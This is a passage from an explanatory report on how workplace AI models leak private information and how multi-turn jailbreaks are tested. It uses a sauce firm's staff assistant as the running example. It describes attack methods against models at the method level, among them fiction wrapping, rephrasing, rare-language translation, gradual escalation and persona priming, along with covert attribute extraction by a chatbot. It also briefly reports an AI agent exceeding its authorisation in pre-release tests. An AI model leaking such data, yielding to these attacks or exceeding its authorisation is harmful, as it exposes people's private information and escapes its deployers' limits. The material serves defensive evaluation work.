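Another weakness is that the index combines everyone into one score. If the assistant discloses all six attributes of one person and only the names and employer of five others, the index is 0.18, and a complete profile passes without a warning. Mishra and colleagues say the index can't fall while every turn discloses something new. That holds for a single person, but the first mention of another person enlarges the denominator and can lower the score. A firm would do better to calculate the index for each person separately and use the highest value.

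One proposal for very long sessions is to let old disclosures fade from the record. This saves memory, but the user can still scroll up and read them.

### Models that can draw the inference

Connecting scattered facts once required a person, but Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could do much of this work. They hand-labelled attributes such as location, age and income for 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments in total, and asked nine models to infer those attributes from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. In one example, it placed the writer in Melbourne because a comment about commuting mentioned a "hook turn", a local traffic manoeuvre.

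The researchers chose the labels using their own judgment, and the Reddit users never confirmed them, so the figure measures agreement with careful human readers. But the models cost about a hundredth as much as those readers. Removing explicit details with a commercial anonymising tool gave only partial protection, lowering GPT-4's accuracy on location from about 86% to 55%.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. That average includes 67.9% accuracy for sex, which random guessing would get right about half the time.

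More recent work identifies people by name instead of only inferring their attributes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. The researchers note that people who publish such links are easier to find than most. Still, an outsider who gets the staff assistant to describe an unnamed employee may need very little else to identify that person.

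### Leakage through memory

Some assistants keep a memory of earlier sessions, so facts can add up over months without anyone collecting them on purpose. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reveal remembered facts to the wrong people. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each and asked models to write messages on their behalf to recipients such as landlords, doctors and lenders. They used GPT-5 to label which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, and they kept only the clear cases.

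When GPT-5 wrote the messages, it had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. A fact counts as leaked if it appears in the wrong message even once, so the percentage can only rise with use. For instance, a fact with a 5% chance of leaking in each reply has a 23% chance of leaking at least once in five replies. The increase therefore doesn't show that the model becomes more careless.

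GPT-4o leaked less, at 14.8% over five runs, but it also left out more than half of the facts the messages needed. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful similarly reduced both leaks and useful content. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that much of the released dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that many of the memories are hard to interpret on their own.

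*CIMemories* counts only facts that a message states in full, so it doesn't test whether harmless facts combine into a secret. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called MemJoin. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and a directory in a third session shows that the code means counselling at a particular clinic. Later, the user asks for help with an ordinary task such as a packing list. MemJoin tests whether the reply unnecessarily states that the user has counselling at that clinic on that date.

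MemJoin has 288 such cases. For each one, three checking models had to agree that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writing the replies. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. It still disclosed the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it received the full history. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three replies revealed the complete secret.

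Disclosure depended on the links between records as well as their contents. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that connected the records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure with one memory system, MemGPT, fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. A check that only searches each record for sensitive words would have given the same result before and after the change.

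They also compared ways of preventing the leak. The table gives percentages of cases for two of the memory systems.

| Measure | A-Mem: secret disclosed | A-Mem: task completed | MemGPT: secret disclosed | MemGPT: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2 | 20.2 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
| Masking personal details | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
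| Removing connecting names and codes | 5.6 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 20.6 |
| Supplying only one record | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Filtering the finished reply | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.3 | 28.1 |

Filtering looks best, but the filter received extra information about what each task permitted. Its gain in completed tasks came mainly from those that required the reply to leave out unrelated personal details. Removing the connections also made the model refuse more often and give less helpful answers on tasks that depended on content. Completion rates were low throughout, so these numbers may not apply to stronger models.

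In MemJoin, the assistant connects the facts itself and states the connection in a message, though nobody is trying to extract anything. A filter could detect that statement. The employee who asked about accounts made the connection in his head, so there was no such statement to detect.

### Leakage through several agents

A firm may also divide its information among several assistants, with one for personnel, one for the rota and one for expenses. Each receives only some of the questions. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this arrangement in 119 invented scenarios. In one, three separate assistants hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can infer that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one.

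An attacking model, Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for each scenario and questioned the agents in turn. The researchers also gave it harmless questions that needed answers from several agents, to measure how much useful work each defence prevented. In the table, the first number is the percentage of sensitive inferences blocked and the second is the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

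| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| It also has a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| It also estimates what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Agents share their histories and vote, and any one can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

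Patil and colleagues conclude that the shared vote gives the best balance, but it has the best average of the two numbers only on Gemini. A single agent voting several times did slightly better on Qwen3-32B, and the list with past questions did slightly better on GPT-5. The differences on those two models are under one percentage point, so choosing between the better defences matters less than using one of them.

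All the stronger defences had a list of the combinations to protect. A real firm would have to write that list itself and, as with the accumulation index, could include only the inferences it had thought of. The shared vote also requires the agents to pool their records of who asked what, which removes some of the privacy gained by separating them.

### Why differential privacy does not carry over simply

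*Differential privacy* gives databases a protection that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker knows or will ask next. A system M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With a small ε, the outputs are almost equally likely whether or not the person's record is in the database, so they reveal little about that person. The system usually does this by adding random noise to its answers. If the payroll database had added noise, subtracting the two sick-day totals would have given a noisy number instead of exactly 22.

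The guarantee weakens predictably as answers accumulate. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, twenty answers together have an ε of at most 2, and the factor e^ε rises from about 1.1 to 7.4. A database can be set to stop answering when the total ε reaches a fixed budget.

A staff assistant can't easily do the same. Noise works for a total, because a manager can plan with a figure that is off by a few days, but a rota with a random wrong name on it is useless. The budget is also awkward, because employees need answers every day and those who might pool their answers have to share one budget. Glukhov and colleagues' scheme for limiting leakage had a similar drawback, since honest users lost answers along with the attacker.

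It is also hard to say what counts as one person's record. Information about the employee on leave is spread over a rota, a calendar, emails and other people's messages, including those of the colleague who is covering. The definition requires specifying what changes when that person's data changes, which is unclear in ordinary office documents. A recipe fits the definition even less well because it isn't one of many similar records.

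Training a model with differential privacy limits what it reveals about its training data, but not what it reads out from a rota it has just opened. Patil and colleagues similarly argue that a system of several agents can leak information even if each agent has privacy guarantees, though they tested only models trained without differential privacy.

The method still suits part of the assistant's work. If managers want to know how many days the firm lost to sickness last month, the assistant can get a noisy total from a protected database without seeing individual records. It can't answer "who is covering accounts this week?" that way, so the firm has to decide who needs the answer to such questions.

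## Scope creep: a conversation that moves away from its stated purpose

A manager planning cover for accounts needs to know who is away this week, but a colleague who is only curious doesn't. If a firm decides who gets an answer based on the purpose of the question, it also has to notice scope creep, where that purpose changes partway through a conversation.

An investigator needs a reference point to recognise scope creep. Mishra and colleagues measure a session's movement from its "declared or initial purpose", but they concede that people using a company chatbot often give a vague purpose or none. An employee who opens with "I have some questions about HR" hasn't stated a purpose specific enough to depart from.

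The other possible reference point is the limits that the organisation places on its assistant. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, the advice is out of scope even if it is medically correct. Such limits are a firmer reference point than a stated purpose because the user can't choose them. If a session has neither a stated purpose nor limits of this kind, scope creep can't occur, and any harm that results has to be classified as something else.

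"Scope creep" can also mean that an AI agent exceeds its authorisation while carrying out a task. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI found this in tests before it shelved the model in September 2026. OpenAI calls the issue "scope authorization", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

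### From the leave policy to a colleague's record

Suppose the sauce firm lets its staff assistant read the leave system, so that supervisors can get help with their own teams' absences. A dispatch supervisor tells the assistant she wants to understand the leave policy.

| Turn | What she asks about | Does it serve her stated purpose? | Is it within the firm's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much sick leave the policy allows | Yes | Yes |
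| 2 | How the firm records different kinds of leave | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Why the total in her own team's leave report looks wrong | No | Yes |
| 4 | Whether the report for accounts has the same fault | No | Yes |
| 5 | What one colleague's record in accounts contains, for comparison | No | No |

At the fifth turn, the assistant opens the record and tells her that the colleague is on medical leave. Each question follows naturally from the one before. Mishra and colleagues describe the same progression, in which a conversation starts with routine help, such as explaining a policy, and reaches the forbidden goal through troubleshooting.

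The two reference points give different results for the third and fourth turns. She has moved away from her original subject, but a supervisor is allowed to ask about a faulty report, and a monitor that stopped her there would annoy many honest people. Only the fifth turn breaks the firm's limits.

She may have wanted the record from the start, or she may really have been chasing an error in a report. The label fits either way because it describes only where the conversation went. Mishra and colleagues also describe a case with no attacker, in which a student asks a tutoring assistant for a hint, then for more specific guidance, and ends up with the full solution. Every request is reasonable, but the student hasn't done the work the assignment was meant to make them do.

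### When the goal moves and when the willingness moves

In scope creep, what the user asks for changes over the conversation. The assistant's willingness to answer may stay the same, whereas behavioural conditioning changes it.

In the supervisor's case, the fresh-session check shows whether there was conditioning as well as scope creep. If the assistant also opens the colleague's record when somebody asks the fifth question in a new session, the case is scope creep without conditioning, and the firm should fix what the assistant can look up for a supervisor in dispatch. If the assistant refuses, both labels apply.

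The driver's session was the opposite case, conditioning without scope creep. The persona-priming conversations in Mishra and colleagues' benchmark are similar. The model plays an unrestricted character in them, and the researchers wrote them to stay on topic so that a monitor watching for a change of subject would have little to detect.

### Honest changes of goal

Users often change their minds during a conversation, and a good assistant adapts. Some researchers call these harmless changes "intent drift". *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that adds, deletes or replaces parts of a task mid-conversation. It grades the result against the user's final goals, so an assistant that sticks to a withdrawn goal can fail.

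*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), a study of assistants that write database queries, has a more exact test. Drift occurs if and only if:

S_pre ⊄ S_post

S_pre is the set of requirements before the change and S_post is the set after it. The condition holds when the user has withdrawn or replaced at least one earlier requirement. If the user only adds requirements, the new turn counts as ordinary continuation in the study.

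By that test, the supervisor's session may not count as drift, because she never takes anything back and each question adds to the last. A detector for changes of mind would therefore be poor at detecting scope creep, even though both are called intent drift.

Letting the user change the goal but not the limits reconciles the two. The written rules for a model in *SIGMA* (2026) take this approach. A user who claims special authority gets no extra permissions unless the operator (the organisation that deploys the model) has allowed users to extend them. A reason for exceeding the limits doesn't count as authorisation either. In a task with several steps, the model must check each step instead of assuming that permission for the first covers the rest.

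Under these rules, the fault in the report explains why the supervisor wants her colleague's record but doesn't entitle her to see it. The rules also make more work for the firm, which has to anticipate exceptions and write them into the limits. If the limits forbid answering questions about ingredients and make no exception for allergies, an employee can't get an answer even for a reason as good as a customer's nut allergy.

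### Measuring the distance from the opening purpose

Mishra and colleagues propose to detect scope creep by comparing the opening purpose with the current state of the conversation. A small model turns each of them into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. If e₀ is the embedding of the opening purpose and eₜ is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t, the drift signal is:

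S₁ = 1 − (e₀ · eₜ) / (‖e₀‖ ‖eₜ‖)

The fraction is the *cosine similarity*. If each list is drawn as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so S₁ can range from 0 to 2. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. An opening purpose of (1, 0) and a current state of (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, so S₁ is 0.4.

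The default warning level is 0.85, which corresponds to a similarity of only 0.15. The angle between the arrows is then about 81 degrees, close to the right angle that represents unrelated texts. (The paper also uses a halved version of the signal and doesn't say outright which version the level applies to. On the halved one, a warning would require a similarity of −0.70, which ordinary conversation would hardly ever reach.)

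A warning therefore means that the conversation has almost nothing left in common with its opening. For example, the supervisor's session could have continued in two ways, with these invented similarities.

| After opening with the leave policy, she asks | Similarity | Signal | Warning at 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a colleague's leave record contains | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
| How to book a delivery van for Thursday | 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes |

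The monitor flags the van but misses the record, because the policy and the record are both about leave. Changing the warning level can't fix this, since any level low enough to catch the record also flags the van. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar result when they compared harmless public chats with attacks of the same length. The chats scored higher on a measure that includes drift because they covered more varied topics.

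Mishra and colleagues call the signal "weak but general" and don't let it trigger an intervention by itself. In their default combined score, they halve it and give it a weight of 0.35, so a move to a completely unrelated subject (S₁ = 1) adds 0.175 towards a warning level of 0.45. The signal also depends on how the system writes the summary. A summary of the whole session will keep mentioning the leave policy, which can hide a late change of direction, while a summary of only the last turn will change with every stray question.

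If the user never states a purpose, one proposed check compares the conversation with the documents the assistant has retrieved over the last few turns. This could catch an assistant that is talking about things it has no documents for. It would work badly in the supervisor's case, because once the assistant retrieves her colleague's record, that record becomes part of the reference point and the conversation looks well grounded just as the leak happens.

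Their suggestion for the tutoring assistant is more promising. The monitor would compare the session with a written policy on what help is allowed, and track whether the replies have changed from explanations to finished answers. A hint and a full solution to the same problem are on the same topic, so the second measure could pick up a change that the first would miss. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that these designs are untested.

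### How well assistants keep to their limits

Scope creep has the least evidence of the four types. Mishra and colleagues' 2026 benchmark has no scope-creep family, so the closest evidence comes from studies of whether assistants stay on topic or within the limits of a deployment.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants with different jobs and ran each on 20 open models. Each assistant's instructions listed what it should and shouldn't answer. The researchers asked each assistant permitted questions, then general-knowledge exam questions unrelated to its job. Finally, they had another model rewrite the exam questions to look like part of the job without changing their content. The table gives the English results for five of the larger models, in percentages.

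| Model | Permitted questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. It overrates models that are fooled by disguised questions, since a model that handled every plain question correctly but refused none of the disguised ones would still score 67. Mistral scores highest because it refuses most of the disguised questions, but it also refuses more than a quarter of the questions it is meant to answer.

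Lei and colleagues write that models failed on an average of 12.24% of plain off-topic questions, and that the rate rose to 70.72% for disguised ones. The table's results for Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 reproduce both numbers, but only if 70.72 is the increase in percentage points. Those three models failed on about 83% of disguised questions.

The exam questions were harmless, and Lei and colleagues treat an answer to one as a sign that the assistant no longer keeps to its limits. That is open to doubt, because a model might answer a stray history question but still refuse to reveal a colleague's medical record. They also tested single questions, with no gradual movement towards them. The disguises are still relevant to scope creep, because the earlier conversation makes the forbidden request look like part of the job. The supervisor, for example, asked for the record as a step in fixing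 a report.

Earlier work on keeping assistants on topic deals less with gradual movement. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) built training conversations in which the user suddenly asks something irrelevant, such as how to get a pilot's licence when they have just booked a flight. An assistant can learn to recognise such a jump, but the supervisor's session doesn't contain one.

Reminders seem to help models refuse off-topic questions. When Lei and colleagues directed the models back to their instructions, refusals improved by 41% for Llama-3.3 70B and 27% for a smaller Qwen-3 model. Directing them back to the user's question gave gains of up to 23%.

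*Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example of a reminder working partway through a conversation. Two models received a fixed set of constraints and then, over several turns, style requests that conflicted with them. GPT-4.1 kept to the constraints throughout. Llama-3.1 8B broke its word limit at the second and third turns, then obeyed it again at the fourth, when the researchers restated the original constraints. This is one short example with a small model, and a word limit is much simpler than a rule about privacy. But a reminder takes little effort, and the sauce firm could repeat its rule on colleagues' records whenever a session turns to the leave system, without having to judge the supervisor's intentions.

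## Testing a model against multi-turn attacks

To find out whether a reminder about colleagues' records would have stopped the dispatch supervisor, the sauce firm can have testers attack a copy of the assistant with the reminder and then without it. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted harmful goals that a judge counts as reached. The rate depends on the attacker, the number of tries and the judge as well as on the model, so the firm has to settle all of these before testing starts.

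### Choosing the forbidden results

The firm first lists the forbidden outcomes, such as somebody working out who is on medical leave. The list needs outcomes for each of the four attack types, because an assistant that resists the driver may still answer the marketing employee's questions.

The test copy should contain an invented recipe and an invented absence, so that the test can't leak the real ones and the testers know the right answer to every goal. They can also change the secret between runs so that a lucky guess doesn't look like a leak.

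Each harmful goal also needs a matching benign conversation, such as one in which a manager plans cover for a good reason. Without these conversations, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A small test can't rule out a low success rate. If an attack fails in all 60 conversations, its true success rate could still be 5%, because an attack with that rate would fail all 60 times in about one in twenty such tests.

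### Fixing the number of tries

The next decision is the budget: how many turns a conversation may have, how often the attacker may retry after a refusal, and how often they may start again in a new session. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A 10% chance per try becomes 65% over ten tries, although the model is no weaker on the tenth try than on the first.

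| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 35% | 35% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |

Real goals differ in difficulty, which lowers these figures. If the assistant always gives in on one goal out of ten and never on the other nine, the average chance per try is still 10%, but ten tries at each goal succeed on only one goal in ten. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on what plain repetition can achieve at a given average, though an attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed it.

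Changing how many replies each attack is allowed can even reverse which one looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two single-prompt attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One wraps the request in layers of fiction, and the other keeps rephrasing it. When the fiction attack had one reply per request and the rephrasing attack had up to 25, rephrasing had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both had at most five, the fiction attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The second comparison also changed how the rephrasing attack searched for a good wording, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

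A tester who picks the budget after seeing the results can therefore choose which success rate to report. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on language model evaluation, recommends fixing a series of budgets beforehand and reporting the results at each. For the sauce firm, that might mean reporting the success rate after one, three and ten conversations per goal.

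### Human or automated attackers

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, had people carry out the attacks. Its 2024 collection holds 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six per conversation. *M2S* (2025) reports that human multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, against defences that kept the success rates of automated single-prompt attacks below 10%.

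That comparison changed both the attacker, from programs to people, and the format, from single prompts to conversations. It is good evidence that the defences were weaker than the automated tests suggested, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from having several turns. Human testing is also slow and needs experts. For a staff assistant, the most useful experts may be colleagues who know what information the storeroom records and how the accounts team arranges its cover, because they would find questions that a general attack program would not generate.

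Automated attacks are cheaper and easier to repeat, but their results depend on how well the attacker plans. Li and colleagues ran three versions of the X-Teaming attack on the same target models, with the same limits on turns and retries. The table gives the percentage of goals each version reached.

| Target model | Plan fixed in advance | Plan adjusted using feedback scores | Plan revised by a language model |
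|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 81 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27 | 34 | 47 |

Better planning helped on every model. Each step changed both the method of planning and the resources behind it, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement. A tester who uses a fixed script learns only how the model handles that script. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, such a tester would have reported 27%, when a better planner could reach 47% without any extra turns.

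A fixed set of attacks is still useful because the firm can rerun it after every change and compare the results. Open-ended testing, in which people or programs look for new attacks, is better at finding failures the firm hadn't thought of. But it can't measure how common those failures are, as Ulurmak and Kurban point out, because the testers were searching for them. The firm can do both, and add whatever the open-ended testers find to the next version of the fixed set.

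### Deciding what counts as success

A reply that contains no refusal may still be useless to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight single-prompt attacks on three small models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. The first method searched for typical refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a success. The second used a trained classifier. The third used a language model, Qwen3-30B, with written instructions to check whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

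One attack translated the requests into languages that models have seen little of, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword search scored it at 96.0%, while Qwen3-30B scored it at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

The trained classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on some attacks and more lenient on others. For example, it gave the fictional attack 0%, while Qwen3-30B gave it 37.3%. Without replies labelled by people, nobody can tell which was more accurate.

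Judge errors also accumulate with the number of replies, so an error rate that hardly matters in a single-prompt test can make a long test unreliable. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and a goal counts as reached if any reply is judged a success. If the errors are independent, a model that never gave a harmful reply would still show an attack success rate of 2% with one reply per goal, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred.

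Before the sauce firm trusts an automated judge, two people should label a sample of the test conversations without seeing its verdicts. The firm should then compare their labels with the judge's verdicts case by case, because a judge can get the overall percentage right while being wrong about many individual conversations. The sample should include benign twins and plenty of partial answers, which are harder to score than clear refusals.

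Many automated attacks also use a judge during the conversation to decide what to try next. If the same judge scores the final result, the attack has already adapted to its feedback. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using separate judges where possible, and disclose that Qwen3-30B also helped to run two of their eight attacks.

### Judging answers that are harmful only together

A judge who reads only the last answer will miss aggregation leakage and most fragmentation. The employee who worked out who was ill got only a holiday calendar in the last answer, so this judge would count his attack as a failure. *MT-JailBench* explains that a judge can score either the latest reply or the whole conversation, and the choice has to suit the attack. If the attacker used several sessions, even one whole conversation may not be enough.

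Even with more text, the judge may still react to how suspicious the user sounds instead of what the user learned. The tester can check the outcome directly by giving everything the assistant disclosed to a separate model, or to a person who doesn't know the secret, and asking them to write out the recipe or name the employee on leave. The tester then compares the answer with the invented recipe or absence in the test copy.

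This test also needs a baseline, because Accounts has five people and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The tester should ask the solver the same question without the assistant's replies, and repeat the test with different people absent. If the solver is right 20% of the time without the replies and 90% of the time with them, the replies leaked the secret. Glukhov and colleagues' leakage formula makes a similar comparison.

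### A single-prompt baseline with the same number of tries

A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker up to ten chances to get a harmful reply. To find out whether the conversation itself helped, the tester has to give single prompts the same number of chances, each in a new session. Otherwise, the multi-turn attack may succeed more often just because it had more tries.

*AutoAdv* (2025), a paper on an automated attack, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn. It attributes the difference to the attack adapting and gradually steering the conversation. But by the formula above, five independent tries at 35% each could give a success rate of up to 88%. Gradual steering may well have helped, but the two percentages would look much the same if each turn had simply been another try.

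In some multi-turn tests, most successes come on the first turn. *PsychJail* (2026) describes a persuasion attack of up to five turns, which the researchers tested with 543 prompts on each of four models. The median success came on turn 1, and the average was between turns 1.20 and 1.37. The researchers had trained the attack to succeed early, so other attacks may behave differently. A test report should include the turn on which each success came, because the final success rate alone doesn't show how many turns the attack needed.

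Repeating the same request can also be enough to get a harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies to each unchanged request, at least one reply succeeded for half of the requests, according to Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the replies and, using informal criteria, put the figure at roughly 42%. The keyword search gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent replies.

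This result shows that a model can refuse a request the first time and answer it later, with no conversation in between. Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, so a current model may behave differently.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Li and colleagues, who found that organised escalation succeeded much more often than repeating a refused request. But their attacker repeated the request inside one conversation, with the model's previous refusal still in its context. That is a weaker form of repetition than starting a new session each time, and none of their three conditions tested ten tries in ten new sessions.

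Their figures suggest that this missing baseline could matter. Direct requests succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-4o, so ten independent tries could have reached up to 72% of the goals. Escalation, with up to ten turns, reached 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the direct rate was 5%, which gives up to 40% over ten tries, and escalation reached 44%. New sessions would probably have done worse than these limits, since models refuse some requests almost every time. But the experiment didn't measure how much worse, so we can't tell how much the escalation added.

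The results of their question-order experiment are harder to explain by repetition, because every version used the same number of questions. On Llama-3 and Gemma 2, a rising order clearly beat repeated mild questions, while on the other five models the gap was no more than 10 percentage points. On the two Vicuna models, a random order did far worse than either. The evidence suggests that organising the questions gives a real advantage on some models, but the size of that advantage over fresh tries remains uncertain.

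The sauce firm can measure it for its own assistant by running each goal as one direct request, as ten single prompts in ten new sessions, and as a conversation of up to ten turns. If the ten single prompts succeed as often as the conversation, the firm's main problem is inconsistent refusals, and a limit on repeated requests may then help more than a monitor for gradual escalation. If the conversation succeeds much more often, the history matters, and a defence that ignores it won't be enough.

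Attacks that get the same number of replies can use very different amounts of computing power. A planner that generates long reasoning before every message uses far more than a program that resends one prompt, so the firm should also record how much computing power each attack used.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Researchers can also test the role of the conversation by condensing a finished multi-turn attack into one prompt, as *M2S* does. If that prompt works, the attacker didn't need to take the model through the steps one at a time. The earlier steps may still have helped, because the prompt can include information from the whole dialogue.

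The difference matters in practice to defenders because a turn-level filter can check the whole of a compressed attack. Gibbs and colleagues' paired tests are a good reason to try both formats.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took a successful attack conversation, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies. If the shorter version scored about as well as the original, the removed messages were not needed in the replay.

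They call the length of the shortest version that works the *effective horizon*:

H = the smallest k for which score(last k messages) ≥ original score − ε

Here ε is the small drop in score that the researchers allow. If an attack has five messages and the last two are enough, H is 2. Dividing H by the original length gives 0.4, or 40% of the messages.

They applied this to two automated attacks, X-Teaming and TROJail, with up to five turns. For successful two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only score 0.5 or 1, so 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks needed only their last message. For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average was 0.51, or between two and three of the five messages.

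These results support the view that many multi-turn attacks are longer than they need to be, but they don't show that an attacker could have started with the short version. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may have needed the earlier turns to discover the later messages. The measure may also slightly overstate how well the short versions work. A five-message attack has four shorter versions to try, and if the model's replies vary at random, one of them may succeed by luck.

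Investigators can also use this method. If the assistant refuses in a fresh-session check, the investigator knows that the history mattered but not which part. The investigator can narrow it down by replaying the last two messages, then the last three. If the driver's final request works again once the two messages before it are restored, the security team can concentrate on those two and ignore most of the earlier conversation.

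### Fifteen commercial models

The most extensive recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when tests show a need for them. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn part had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. The table gives the percentage success rates for some of the models.

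| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in the multi-turn test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

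The gap between the two columns doesn't measure what the extra turns added. The report doesn't describe matching the two sets of attacks by goal or number of tries. The researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were known to work well, which could raise the success rate in one column more than the other. This may partly explain why all three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test.

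The multi-turn percentages are shares of attacks, not shares of conversations in which something went wrong. There were nearly five attacks for every conversation. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if every attack were an independent trial. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins are wider.

The Grok 4.1 Fast result is the cleanest because the researchers changed only one setting between tests. When they turned on reasoning, so that the model works through a problem before it answers, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A firm should therefore test the exact settings it will use. Conley and Chang tested the models without the standing instructions, content filters and other controls of a finished product, so the sauce firm's assistant could do better or worse than the underlying model.

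### Why success rates from different papers can't be ranked

*MT-JailBench* reran five published attacks on the same 159 harmful goals and changed the testing conditions one at a time. In the generous setting, each attack kept its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. In the strict setting, each attack had at most ten exchanges and couldn't start again after failing. It also compared each attack's own judge with a rule requiring three judges to agree. The table gives the percentages for GPT-5.

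| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Strict budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges agree | Strict budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
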